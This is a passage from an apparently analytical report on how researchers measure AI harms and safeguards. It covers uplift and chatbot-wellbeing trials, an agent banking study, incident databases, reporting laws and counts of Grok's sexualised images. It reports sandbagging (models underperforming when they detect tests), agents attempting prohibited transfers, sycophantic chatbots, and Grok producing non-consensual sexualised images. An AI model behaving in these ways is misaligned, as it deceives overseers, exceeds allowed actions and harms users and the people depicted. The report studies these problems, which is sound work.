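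Such a trial would need about 220 people per group, or 660 in all, to detect the difference between 18% and 9% with the conventional 80% power. That is more than four times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. That would take about 370 people per group.

They also object to treating "no significant difference" as proof of safety. Researchers should instead decide in advance how much uplift would matter, then test whether the true uplift is below that threshold. Vaccaro and colleagues give fivefold as an example threshold. The upper limit in the biology trial was 2.62, which is reassuring if the threshold is fivefold but not if it is twofold.

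Existing studies rarely come close to this. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations of uplift on harmful tasks, four of which do not give the number of participants. Their estimates include 0.94 for teams planning biological attacks in a study by RAND, a research organisation, and 2.5 for people using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to draft plans for acquiring bioweapons. Participants in the biology trial could also use Claude Opus 4, but the estimated benefit was smaller. This may be because a chatbot helps more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, but the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

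Outsiders can't run the three-group trial on a leading commercial model without the developer's cooperation, because the developer controls the safeguards. Such cooperation can give the industry a say in whether results are published. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, helped fund the biology trial and had a representative on the advisory board that authorised its publication. The funders had no authority over the trial's design or conduct, but a monitor that needs such a board's approval to publish is not independent.

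### Trials with chatbot users

Harms to users' own wellbeing are easier to study in experiments, because the volunteers are the people who might be harmed. Since 2025, several teams have randomly assigned people to chatbots that behave differently and followed those people for days or weeks.

The trial closest to the three-group design tested sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a chatbot that affirmed their views, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. If neutrality is the safety measure, the people given the affirming chatbot are the comparison group without it.

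Users of the affirming chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people, but they came closer to preferring the chatbot over friends and family for advice. An earlier live-chat experiment, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), linked sycophantic replies to less willingness to repair a conflict and a stronger desire to use the chatbot again.

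People may not choose the safer version. When Ibrahim and colleagues let another 500 people try all three chatbots without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the affirming one. A developer that made its chatbot neutral might lose users like these to a competitor, and a trial that assigns each person a chatbot cannot detect that loss.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) studied emotional attachment. They altered the internal workings of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model, to make five versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. The 2,028 participants, all British adults, each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

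The warmer versions made users sadder when conversations ended than the colder versions did, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale, but had no detectable effect on emotional health. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who grew more attached to the chatbot while liking it less, a pattern they regard as a sign of dependence. They estimated one additional case for every 23 people who used a warmer version instead of a colder one.

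Attachment was strongest at a moderate level of warmth. A developer that toned down an extremely effusive chatbot might make its users more attached. A trial with only two versions could easily miss this pattern. Because Llama is open-weight, outsiders could repeat the experiment without a developer's permission, though the model is much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an emotionally engaging voice. After they adjusted for time spent, voice users were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users. But people with the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared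 with 4.4 for text users, so time spent was partly a result of the assignment. Adjusting for it loses some of the protection against bias that randomisation provides.

Fang and colleagues also found that heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. Nobody assigned people to heavy use, so it may have caused their loneliness or resulted from it. Average loneliness fell during the trial, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the change.

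A control group matters even more in long studies of people who are unwell. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 users of a mental health chatbot for up to a year. All had at least moderate symptoms at the start, and their symptoms of depression and anxiety fell substantially within 10 weeks. People often seek help when they feel worst, so some would have improved without the chatbot. The study had no comparison group, so its results can't show how many.

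No published trial appears to have randomly assigned users to a self-harm safeguard and then measured self-harm, although companies do have such safeguards. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) set out to put one into practice, with people overseeing how a chatbot detects and escalates suicide risk, and describes research on such procedures as limited.

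One obstacle is sample size. If 1 in 1,000 users seriously harmed themselves during a trial and the safeguard halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 people per group to detect the effect. All of these trials were far smaller, but a company with millions of users could run one that large.

### Attempts that a safeguard blocks

Some safeguards block a model's actions without changing its behaviour. These safeguards matter most for agents, which can send money or delete files. To judge them, researchers need to count both attempted and completed violations.

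In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) gave two open models control of a simulated bank account. The rules prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. In one setting the software blocked prohibited transfers, and in the other it recorded them but let them through. The researchers also gave the models the same requests without any tools, so they could only reply in text.

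In text, Llama 3.1 never broke the rules. With tools, on requests that required some arithmetic, it attempted a prohibited transfer in 82% of cases when the software blocked such transfers, and completed one in 41% of cases when the software allowed them.

The figures from Yu and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the block suppressed about half of the violations. The 41% comes from the setting where nothing was blocked, so the block cannot explain why it is lower than 82%. Something else must differ between the settings. In the example they give, the model tried to send $2,000 at once in one setting and split it into two payments in the other. That is odd, because they say that the model received the same information in both and that they had removed randomness from its answers. The paper also gives the number of cases as 50 in one place and 100 in another.

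Counting attempts is useful regardless of that gap. In the blocking setting, the software was assumed to catch every prohibited transfer, so completed violations were zero by design. The model still attempted prohibited transfers in 82% of cases, and counting only completed harm would have made the agent look safe.

Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 payments. The first attempts 800 prohibited transfers, and a filter stops 99% of them, so 8 go through. The second has no filter and attempts only 8, all of which go through. Their records of harm are the same, but if the filter fails for the next 1,000 payments, the first agent would complete 800 prohibited transfers while the second would still complete 8. Even a fall in the filter's success rate from 99% to 95% would raise the first agent's total from 8 to 40.

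Blocking a harmful transfer prevents a financial loss, so containment should count as a benefit. But that benefit lasts only as long as the filter works, and an attacker or a software update can suddenly weaken it. A monitor that records the rates of both attempted and completed transfers can estimate how much harm prevention depends on the filter. Monitors should also choose the unit of counting carefully, because an agent that retries after each refusal can produce many blocked attempts from a single task.

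### How far the results carry over

The trials with comparison groups described here lasted between five days and eight weeks, which may be too short to detect some effects. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional topics for a month had slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed politics, while a single conversation had no such effect. The warmer chatbots also lost much of their appeal over the month. A trial that ended after the first session would have missed both effects.

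Researchers also have to replace most dangerous tasks with safe ones. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants practised the steps separately rather than as one project. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and required expertise, then checking whether uplift on a safe task predicts uplift on a similar dangerous one. This check requires measuring uplift on the dangerous task as well. Researchers could do this for mildly harmful tasks, but for weapons they would have to extrapolate.

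Volunteers differ from the attackers and distressed users of most concern. A student paid by the hour may give up sooner than a determined attacker, who may also have training, accomplices and more than eight weeks. But most would-be attackers lack the fully equipped laboratory that volunteers are given. Participants in the ChatGPT trial received $100 for completing the study, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Someone who chats for five minutes a day as part of a paid study may react differently from someone who turns to a chatbot in despair.

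Some evidence suggests that people at risk want different safeguards from other people. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) reports a survey that asked people to rank possible chatbot responses to a user who is thinking of suicide. Respondents who had not had suicidal thoughts in the past year clearly preferred responses that offered crisis resources or a handover to a human. Their preference score was +1.30, where zero means no preference, compared with +0.07 among respondents with at least two risk markers. The survey did not measure outcomes, and an unpopular response may still save lives. But a safeguard that tests well on general volunteers could drive away the users it is meant for.

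Models can also behave differently when tested. Vaccaro and colleagues warn of "sandbagging", in which a model underperforms or refuses during an evaluation, concealing abilities that may surface after release. This can bias a comparison in either direction. Suppose safety training cuts a model's compliance with dangerous requests from 80% to 50% in ordinary use, but the trained model also detects signs of a test and complies with only 10% there. The test would show a fall of 70 percentage points, while the real fall is 30. If instead the model was already cautious in tests before the training, the training would seem to have no effect. Randomisation does not help, because every group uses the model under test conditions. Researchers can make tests resemble ordinary use, or check the results against real conversations, which usually requires data from the developer.

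Experiments are also limited because withholding a safeguard from some participants can be unethical. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-day trial at Google DeepMind in which 992 people sought relationship advice from chatbots that either had or lacked personal information about them. In a pilot, the researchers noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion in a conversation, so they rewrote its instructions for every group before the main trial. This protected the participants, but the trial could not measure the effect of the new instructions because no group used the old ones.

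Hong and colleagues could withhold classifiers because their materials were harmless and their laboratory was supervised. Researchers could not ethically give suicidal users a chatbot that lacks crisis support, but they can compare two versions that both offer protection. Respondents in the suicide survey were divided over connecting the user to a human immediately, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last. Because they disagreed so much, a trial could fairly assign some users to that response and others to an acknowledgement followed by crisis resources, which ranked first overall. The trial would show which version works better, but not how many people either protects compared with no safeguard.

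## Incident databases and mandatory reports

Trials run for weeks and rarely involve real harm. The main public sources on harm that has already happened are incident databases, which researchers and the OECD compile mostly from the news. Governments have also begun to require companies to report serious incidents. Both produce counts, which can rise because of greater danger, more use or better reporting.

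### How the databases collect cases

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced archive. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and people are urged to do so even if they are unsure whether an event qualifies. Editors then decide which events to include. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), the archive held over 750 incidents in 2024. By October 2025 it held 1,200.

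The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors: whether a specific event occurred, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped cause the event, whether someone suffered harm or nearly did, and whether at least one source supports the essentials. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether each one is true. They file all articles about the same event under one incident, so repeated coverage doesn't raise the count, but the database doesn't include events that nobody writes about.

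The editors' rule on near misses makes the archive hard to use for judging safety measures. They log a near miss if a robot swings dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own movement and shuts down, because a built-in safeguard did its job. The archive therefore contains few records of safeguards that worked. It also can't show whether a fall in incidents means that filters stopped more attacks or that fewer people attacked.

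Editors also leave out most harm that is spread thinly. If a study finds a pattern but doesn't identify individual events, they file it as an "issue" rather than an incident. They can, however, count a fraud campaign as one incident and a single scam within it as another if a separate record would be useful to readers. That makes sense for an archive that people search for precedents, but the total number of incidents then depends partly on what editors find useful.

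The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of volunteers. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (harm occurred), hazards (harm plausibly could have occurred), and events that are neither. If most of the articles about an event labeled an incident describe only a hazard, the software relabels it as a hazard.

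The OECD monitor's software collects articles for four days after an event. The OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event, so a death that returns to the news when a trial opens could be counted twice. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older cases, so for now a graph that spans that date mixes two methods. The monitor's current output is unclear, since the OECD gives it as around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one place and 30 in another. The OECD acknowledges that the monitor probably captures only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards.

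### Why 362 incidents may not be worse than 149

Stanford University's AI Index, an annual survey of the field that draws on the AI Incident Database, counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) presents these figures as an acceleration of documented harm. It adds, probably correctly, that the counts are severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose incidents. Underreporting would not affect the trend if the share of incidents that went unreported had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did.

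The AI Index's incident count grew 2.43-fold in two years, which is equally consistent with a rise or a fall in the harm rate. If use of AI doubled over that time and reporting stayed constant, the harm rate rose by about 21%. If use tripled and reporting stayed constant, it fell by 19%. It also fell by 19% if use doubled and each incident became 1.5 times as likely to reach the database.

TIME attributes the rise in reported incidents partly to greater media attention. In a presentation on its monitor, the OECD reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of all AI news events remained stable. A stable share could mean that journalists were simply writing more about AI, or that use and harm were growing together.

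The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage over time. These shares don't reliably measure changes in harm, because if stories about cyberattacks multiply, the share for child safety can fall while more children come to harm.

The databases can also influence the coverage they collect. In early 2026, the AI Incident Database's blog described fraud using deepfakes (realistic AI-made voices, images or video) as "a default business model". Four days later, *The Guardian* ran a headline about fraud "on an industrial scale" and attributed the finding to a study. Such stories may prompt more victims and journalists to report incidents.

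### Borrowing from disease surveillance

Epidemiologists have faced similar problems for decades, because not every sick person sees a doctor and test results arrive late. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies epidemiological methods to the AI Incident Database and makes three corrections.

The first correction is for delay. Incidents take time to reach the database, so the counts for the latest months are always too low. Abraham and colleagues measured past delays and scaled up the recent counts accordingly. If only half of a month's incidents have usually arrived by now, they double that month's count. The average delay was 170 days for self-driving cars, while the median was one day for deepfakes since 2021.

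The second correction is for exposure. For self-driving cars, they divided incidents by the autonomous miles that companies reported in California. Nobody counts deepfakes, so they used the number of "stars", a kind of public bookmark, that eight deepfake tools had received on the software site GitHub. They halved the weight of each star every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. Stars measure a tool's popularity among GitHub users, and may be a poor measure of use by criminals who rely on a paid app.

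The third correction is for media attention, which they measured by Google searches for "deepfake" and included in a regression. A typical rise in searches was associated with 88% more recorded incidents, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no relationship (p = 0.121). Searches are an imperfect control because shocking incidents also cause them, so adjusting for searches can remove some of the real change in harm along with the effect of publicity. Abraham and colleagues made no such correction for self-driving cars because they judged that spikes in coverage were too brief to matter.

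With the corrected figures, they place each type of harm in one of six phases:

- no evidenced occurrence: nobody has recorded an incident, which may only mean that nobody looked
- rare occurrence: incidents are sporadic and show no sustained growth
- rapid expansion and unmitigated: incidents grow faster than use
- endemic and unmitigated: the rate has settled at a high level
- endemic and mitigated: incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm
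- rare and mitigated: incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work

The phases are meant to guide policy. Rapid expansion, for example, would call for an immediate investigation, while a rare harm would need only monitoring.

The phase assigned to each month depends on how its incident count compares with the average and whether the count is rising. The rules use no information about mitigation, so the "mitigated" label is not evidence that a safety measure was working. In the self-driving data, 26 months, apparently those with exactly one incident, switch between "mitigated" and "unmitigated" depending on where the analyst sets one threshold. The paper gives this threshold as 0.3 standard deviations above the average, but the published results match a threshold of 0.5.

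### What the press missed about self-driving cars

California's mandatory reports on self-driving cars offer a rare chance to check press-based incident records against a better source. Companies that test these cars on the state's public roads must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, or face penalties.

Abraham and colleagues compared the two records month by month. They give the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The database recorded 0 to 4 incidents a month, and the DMV recorded 0 to 22 collisions. The correlation between them was 0.123, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship, so the press-based count accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in mandatory reports. Shifting the series by up to six months to allow for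 late coverage raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The phases agreed no better. The two series received the same phase label in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. Here it is (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

Some of this disagreement was unavoidable. The press-based series had no incident in 46 of the 85 months, and the DMV series never received the label "no evidenced occurrence", so the labels could not match in those months. Agreement was still poor in the other 39 months, when the labels matched 13 times, compared with roughly 8 expected by chance.

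The records also cover different things. The DMV's reports come from tests in California, whereas the database includes other places, Tesla's driver-assistance system and an incident involving the navigation app Waze during a wildfire. A low correlation was therefore likely even if journalists had covered every Californian crash. The comparison shows that this press-based list is a bad substitute for the DMV's record, but not how much of the difference is due to journalists' choices about what to cover.

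In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian, and the company suspended its operations. In the DMV's record, Cruise's collisions fell from between six and eight a month to nearly zero. In the press-based record, the risk score rose after the suspension because coverage increased, so someone who relied on the press could have concluded that taking the cars off the road had made things worse. The DMV's figures fell because the cars were no longer operating, which shows that mandatory reports can capture a sudden change, but not that anyone's driving improved.

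Dividing incidents by miles driven should help separate how dangerous self-driving cars are from how much they are used. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the database recorded 39 self-driving incidents while companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, or 1.67 incidents per million miles. The rate fell by an average of 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, which would add up to about 1.1 over the four years. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in deployment, rather than growing risk, explains the number of incidents.

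Their data can't establish that. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274), and reliably detecting even a halving of the rate would take about 68 incidents, but the data include only 39. The rate also divides press-reported incidents from several places by miles from one state. Dividing the DMV's collision figures by its mileage figures would be a more direct test.

Because the corrected counts did so badly, Abraham and colleagues propose that a panel of experts should assign the phases, with the database as one input. They tried this themselves by reading the reports, and identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the turning points. Two of these matched important changes in the DMV's record. However, the researchers had already seen that record and knew the industry's history, so a fair test would need experts who knew neither.

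They also assume that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the number of incidents depends mostly on miles driven. This may be true of self-driving cars, but a monitor that assumes the harm rate does not rise cannot detect an increase.

### Did any policy reduce deepfake harm?

Deepfakes are harder to monitor because there is no mandatory record to check against. Abraham and colleagues analysed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025, and found an average of 0.2 a month until mid-2020 and 6.5 a month from March 2022. They conclude that deepfake harm moved from dormant to endemic in March 2022 and has remained endemic since.

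Recorded incidents clearly increased, but it is less certain when the change happened and what it means. Abraham and colleagues link the change to the release of face-swapping tools such as Roop, but elsewhere they say Roop led to a surge in use in 2023. When they varied how quickly old tools lose weight in the analysis, the break moved to February 2022 or September 2021. In the last eight months of the data, the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most in any period, but the risk score returned to about average because the tools had gained so many GitHub stars. Whether this means deepfakes were at their most harmful or back to normal depends on how well stars measure use.

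Abraham and colleagues then tested 22 laws, platform rules and other initiatives by comparing the average risk score in the three months before each with the three months after. The best result was for a deepfake policy that TikTok introduced in August 2020. The score fell from 0.05 standard deviations above average to 1.73 below, and the drop remained significant after a correction for multiple tests (p = 0.002). They conclude from this that rules work when they act on a platform that can enforce them, whereas broad frameworks such as the EU's AI Act cannot reach anonymous users.

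The TikTok result cannot support that conclusion. At 0.2 to 0.3 incidents a month, a three-month period contains less than one incident on average, and between 41% and 55% of such periods would contain none. One incident more or less could change the score dramatically. The incidents also come from every platform, so a drop would not be specific to TikTok.

The score's design adds to the doubt. It compares recorded incidents with the number a regression predicts from tool popularity, searches and a curved time trend, so it can fall because the prediction rose. That seems to have happened here, at least in part. Recorded incidents averaged 0.2 a month up to June 2020 and 0.3 a month from July 2020 to February 2022, yet the average score fell from −0.05 to −0.83.

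In the same test, a competition to detect deepfakes appeared to raise risk as much as TikTok's policy appeared to lower it. After Facebook launched the competition in December 2019, the score rose by 1.77 (p = 0.006). Abraham and colleagues suggest that the competition led more adversaries to discover deepfakes, but the simpler explanation is that the scores were very unstable when incidents were so rare. A group of early laws and platform bans around January 2020 also preceded a significant rise in the score.

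For self-driving cars, none of the 17 events tested had a significant effect. Of the eight expected to reduce risk, three were followed by a fall and four by a rise. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian and the company stopped testing within days, so no monthly comparison could separate the effect of the crash from the effect of the company's response.

In an appendix, Abraham and colleagues rightly call the deepfake comparisons descriptive, because other events may have occurred in the same months. Their study is most valuable for showing that a list of press reports, even after careful correction, did not reproduce the pattern in a mandatory record.

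### What the law now requires

Mandatory reports could record harms without relying on press coverage, but legislators have set the reporting threshold so high that few harms will qualify. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares the main definitions of an incident.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, the most heavily trained general-purpose systems. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services:

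- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage, leads to actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model and someone is killed or injured
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

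New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition. An earlier version would have covered incidents with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more broadly, to include any death or serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring, must report these incidents to national authorities. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty to report to the European Commission's AI Office. A voluntary code of practice for these developers explains how to report and adds serious cybersecurity breaches to the list, including the theft of a model's weights, whether or not anyone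 is hurt.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Main high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
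| EU, general-purpose models | Under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Duty in force since August 2025, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The postponement came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments the EU adopted in 2026. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the package also extends Article 73's deadlines and fines through a new paragraph in Article 75, which deals with systems built on general-purpose models.

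Such duties are uncommon elsewhere. The same survey has 105 entries on serious-incident reporting in twenty jurisdictions, of which 27 record a rule or recommendation and 78 record a confirmed absence of one. Australia and the UK each have more than 40 provisions on general-purpose AI, but only two in each country concern incident reports.

The public will see little of what companies report. California exempts the reports from its public records law and instead requires its Office of Emergency Services to publish an anonymised, aggregated summary each year from January 2027. Under the AI Act, companies report to regulators, who do not have to publish each report. There is therefore no official series of incidents reported under these laws yet. California's summaries will not identify the developer involved in an incident, so outsiders will not be able to use them to compare companies that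 adopted a safety measure with companies that did not.

The thresholds create another difficulty because developers can often see a dangerous event but not the injury that follows. If thieves copy a model's weights and use them in an attack a year later, the developer knows about the theft, but only the victims know about the attack. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) finds that, of the triggers in the AI Act and California's SB 53, only SB 53's deception clause clearly applies before anyone has confirmed harm. The paper recommends earlier reports where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result.

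Most harms in this report's earlier examples would never reach California's office. For example, a fraudster who empties a thousand bank accounts with a chatbot's help does not cause 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. Under SB 53, a year with no reports could mean that the models were safe, that developers failed to notice an incident, or that many people were harmed in ways the law does not cover.

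### From a list to a rate

Four additions would make incident records more useful, and the self-driving data show why a duty to report comes first. Without that duty, the chance that an incident is recorded depends on news coverage, and no correction has reliably removed this effect. Requiring reports makes the chance higher and more stable, provided that regulators check for missing reports, but it covers only incidents the company notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so a law that counted only automatic alerts would have missed more than a third of them.

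Exposure data are equally necessary, and they must match the incidents in place, period and product. Miles driven in California are a poor denominator for crashes in other states. For a chatbot, the denominator would be the number of monthly conversations by model version, country and age group, figures that only the developer has. Sidhu and colleagues compare what the European Commission, the OECD and researchers at Georgetown University want incident reports to contain. The common elements are dates, the systems involved, causes and impact, but not the amount of use. A regulator could collect usage data separately, as California's DMV does with mileage.

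Definitions also have to stay fixed, but the AI Incident Database describes its criteria as a "growing rule set". The database contrasts AI with aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Sidhu and colleagues consider it unsolved whether a repeated failure is one incident or many. If a hospital chatbot gives the same wrong dose to 40 patients, one regulator might record one incident and another 40. Regulators could avoid this choice by recording both the number of failures and the number of people harmed.

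Counting near misses would produce a usable rate sooner, though a rate can be calculated without them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, no widely adopted system collects near misses for AI, although other high-risk industries collect them routinely. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown, recommends collecting reports of frequent minor problems as well as rare severe ones. Abraham and colleagues suggest protecting companies from liability when they voluntarily disclose near misses. That would probably produce more reports, but the count would rise and fall with companies' willingness to disclose. A near-miss rate therefore requires a separate reporting duty and a separate, fixed definition that includes attempts stopped by a built-in safeguard.

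Mandatory reporting can make estimates of harm much more precise. Abraham and colleagues had 75 press-reported incidents involving self-driving cars and 793 mandatory collision reports. If exposure is the same before and after a safety measure, 75 events are barely enough to detect a halving of the harm rate, while 793 are enough to detect a 20% fall.

California's system works for cars because the company knows when its vehicles collide and how far they have driven. Chatbot developers can be required to report how much their products are used, but they rarely witness the harm, so the number of people harmed has to come from victims, banks, hospitals or the police.

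## Harm that outsiders can measure for themselves

Some harms happen in public, where anyone can count them. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of women and children to show them in bikinis or underwear. Grok posted the altered pictures publicly from its own X account. When X introduced two restrictions in January 2026, outsiders could therefore try to measure their effect on this harm without the company's help.

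The Independent reported that X limited Grok's image tools to paying subscribers on 9 January and added technical restrictions on undressing people in images on 14 January. Other accounts differ by a day on either date, possibly because of time zones.

### Counting Grok's images

AI Forensics, a European non-profit, began collecting data before either restriction. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) covers 20,000 images that Grok posted for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January, collected without selecting for content. Google's Gemini model classified the images by whether they showed a person, and by that person's apparent age and level of dress. In 53% of the images someone was in minimal attire, such as underwear or a bikini, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. A manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions.

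The follow-up, AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), reports that the share had fallen below 10% by 13–14 January. It does not give the size of the later sample, but chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall, because even with only 100 images the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. The follow-up carelessly describes 50,000 posts from the first study as requests for images, although Bouchaud had collected all kinds of posts mentioning Grok and estimated that at least a quarter asked for an image.

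Several other groups counted images in the same weeks. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a *New York Times* analysis, used two AI models to examine 525,000 images and estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk sued in 2023 over an earlier study of X, randomly sampled 20,000 of 4.6 million images. It classed 12,995 of the sample as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Bloomberg's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher. *Grok'd*, by CIR, a non-profit that investigates online abuse, covers a single hour on 7 January.

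| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Number per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 11,400 |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | 8,300 |
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images | 6,700 |
| CIR | One hour on 7 January | Abusive requests found by keyword | 1,640 |

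The hourly figures for the first two rows are averages over the whole period. Much of the variation probably comes from differences in definitions and data access. CIR searched for particular words and could not collect everything, because X limits how much data outsiders can download. A monitor that used Conger and colleagues' definition in one month and CCDH's in the next would record a rise of more than a third even if nothing had changed.

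Estimates can also lose their caveats as people repeat them. CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and scaled this up to about 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026) reports this in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. But CCDH's figure is a central estimate rather than a minimum, and it is not a count of illegal images because CCDH's definition of "sexualised" includes swimwear.

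### Did the restrictions cause the fall?

The share of images that are sexualised can fall while the number of sexualised images rises. Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, or about 490,000 a day. If half were sexualised, Grok posted 245,000 sexualised images a day. If the share then fell to 10% but total output rose fivefold, that number would stay the same. If the share fell to 10% and the paywall cut total output to 100,000 a day, the number would fall by 96%, to 10,000. Conger and colleagues report that the paywall significantly reduced the number of images, so the number of sexualised images on X probably fell by a larger percentage than the share did.

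The count also has to be compared with what would have happened without the restriction. Requests surged on 31 December, after Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. In the nine days before, Grok had posted only about 35,000 images a day. If the craze had passed and output had returned to that level, the number of images would have fallen by 93% without any restriction.

Grok's users also changed. AI Forensics found that verified users accounted for 22% of Grok's images before the paywall and nearly all of them afterwards. If, hypothetically, 65% of the images made for unverified users showed minimal attire, compared with 10% of those made for verified users, the overall share before the paywall would be 0.78 × 65% + 0.22 × 10%, or 53%. Shutting out unverified users would reduce that share to 10%, even if Grok treated every request as before.

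In that case the paywall would have reduced the number of people harmed on X, and the technical block would have had no effect. Comparing verified users' images before and after 9 January would help separate the two effects, though some of the worst offenders may have bought subscriptions in the meantime. AI Forensics' brief does not include this comparison.

The timing makes the block's effect even harder to isolate. AI Forensics measured the lower share on 13 and 14 January, and X announced the block on the 14th. Either X had tightened Grok's filters before the announcement, or something else had already lowered the share. Daily counts from mid-December to the end of January, split by type of user, would show whether the share fell in one step or two and whether it began falling before the paywall.

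Conger and colleagues found separate evidence that Grok itself changed. After the announcement, its public account largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, and a change of users cannot explain this. But it still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. If Gemini does not classify a leotard as minimal attire, such substitutions lower the measured share even though women still find sexualised pictures of themselves online. AI Forensics also notes that some violations involve little bare skin, such as removing a Muslim woman's hijab.

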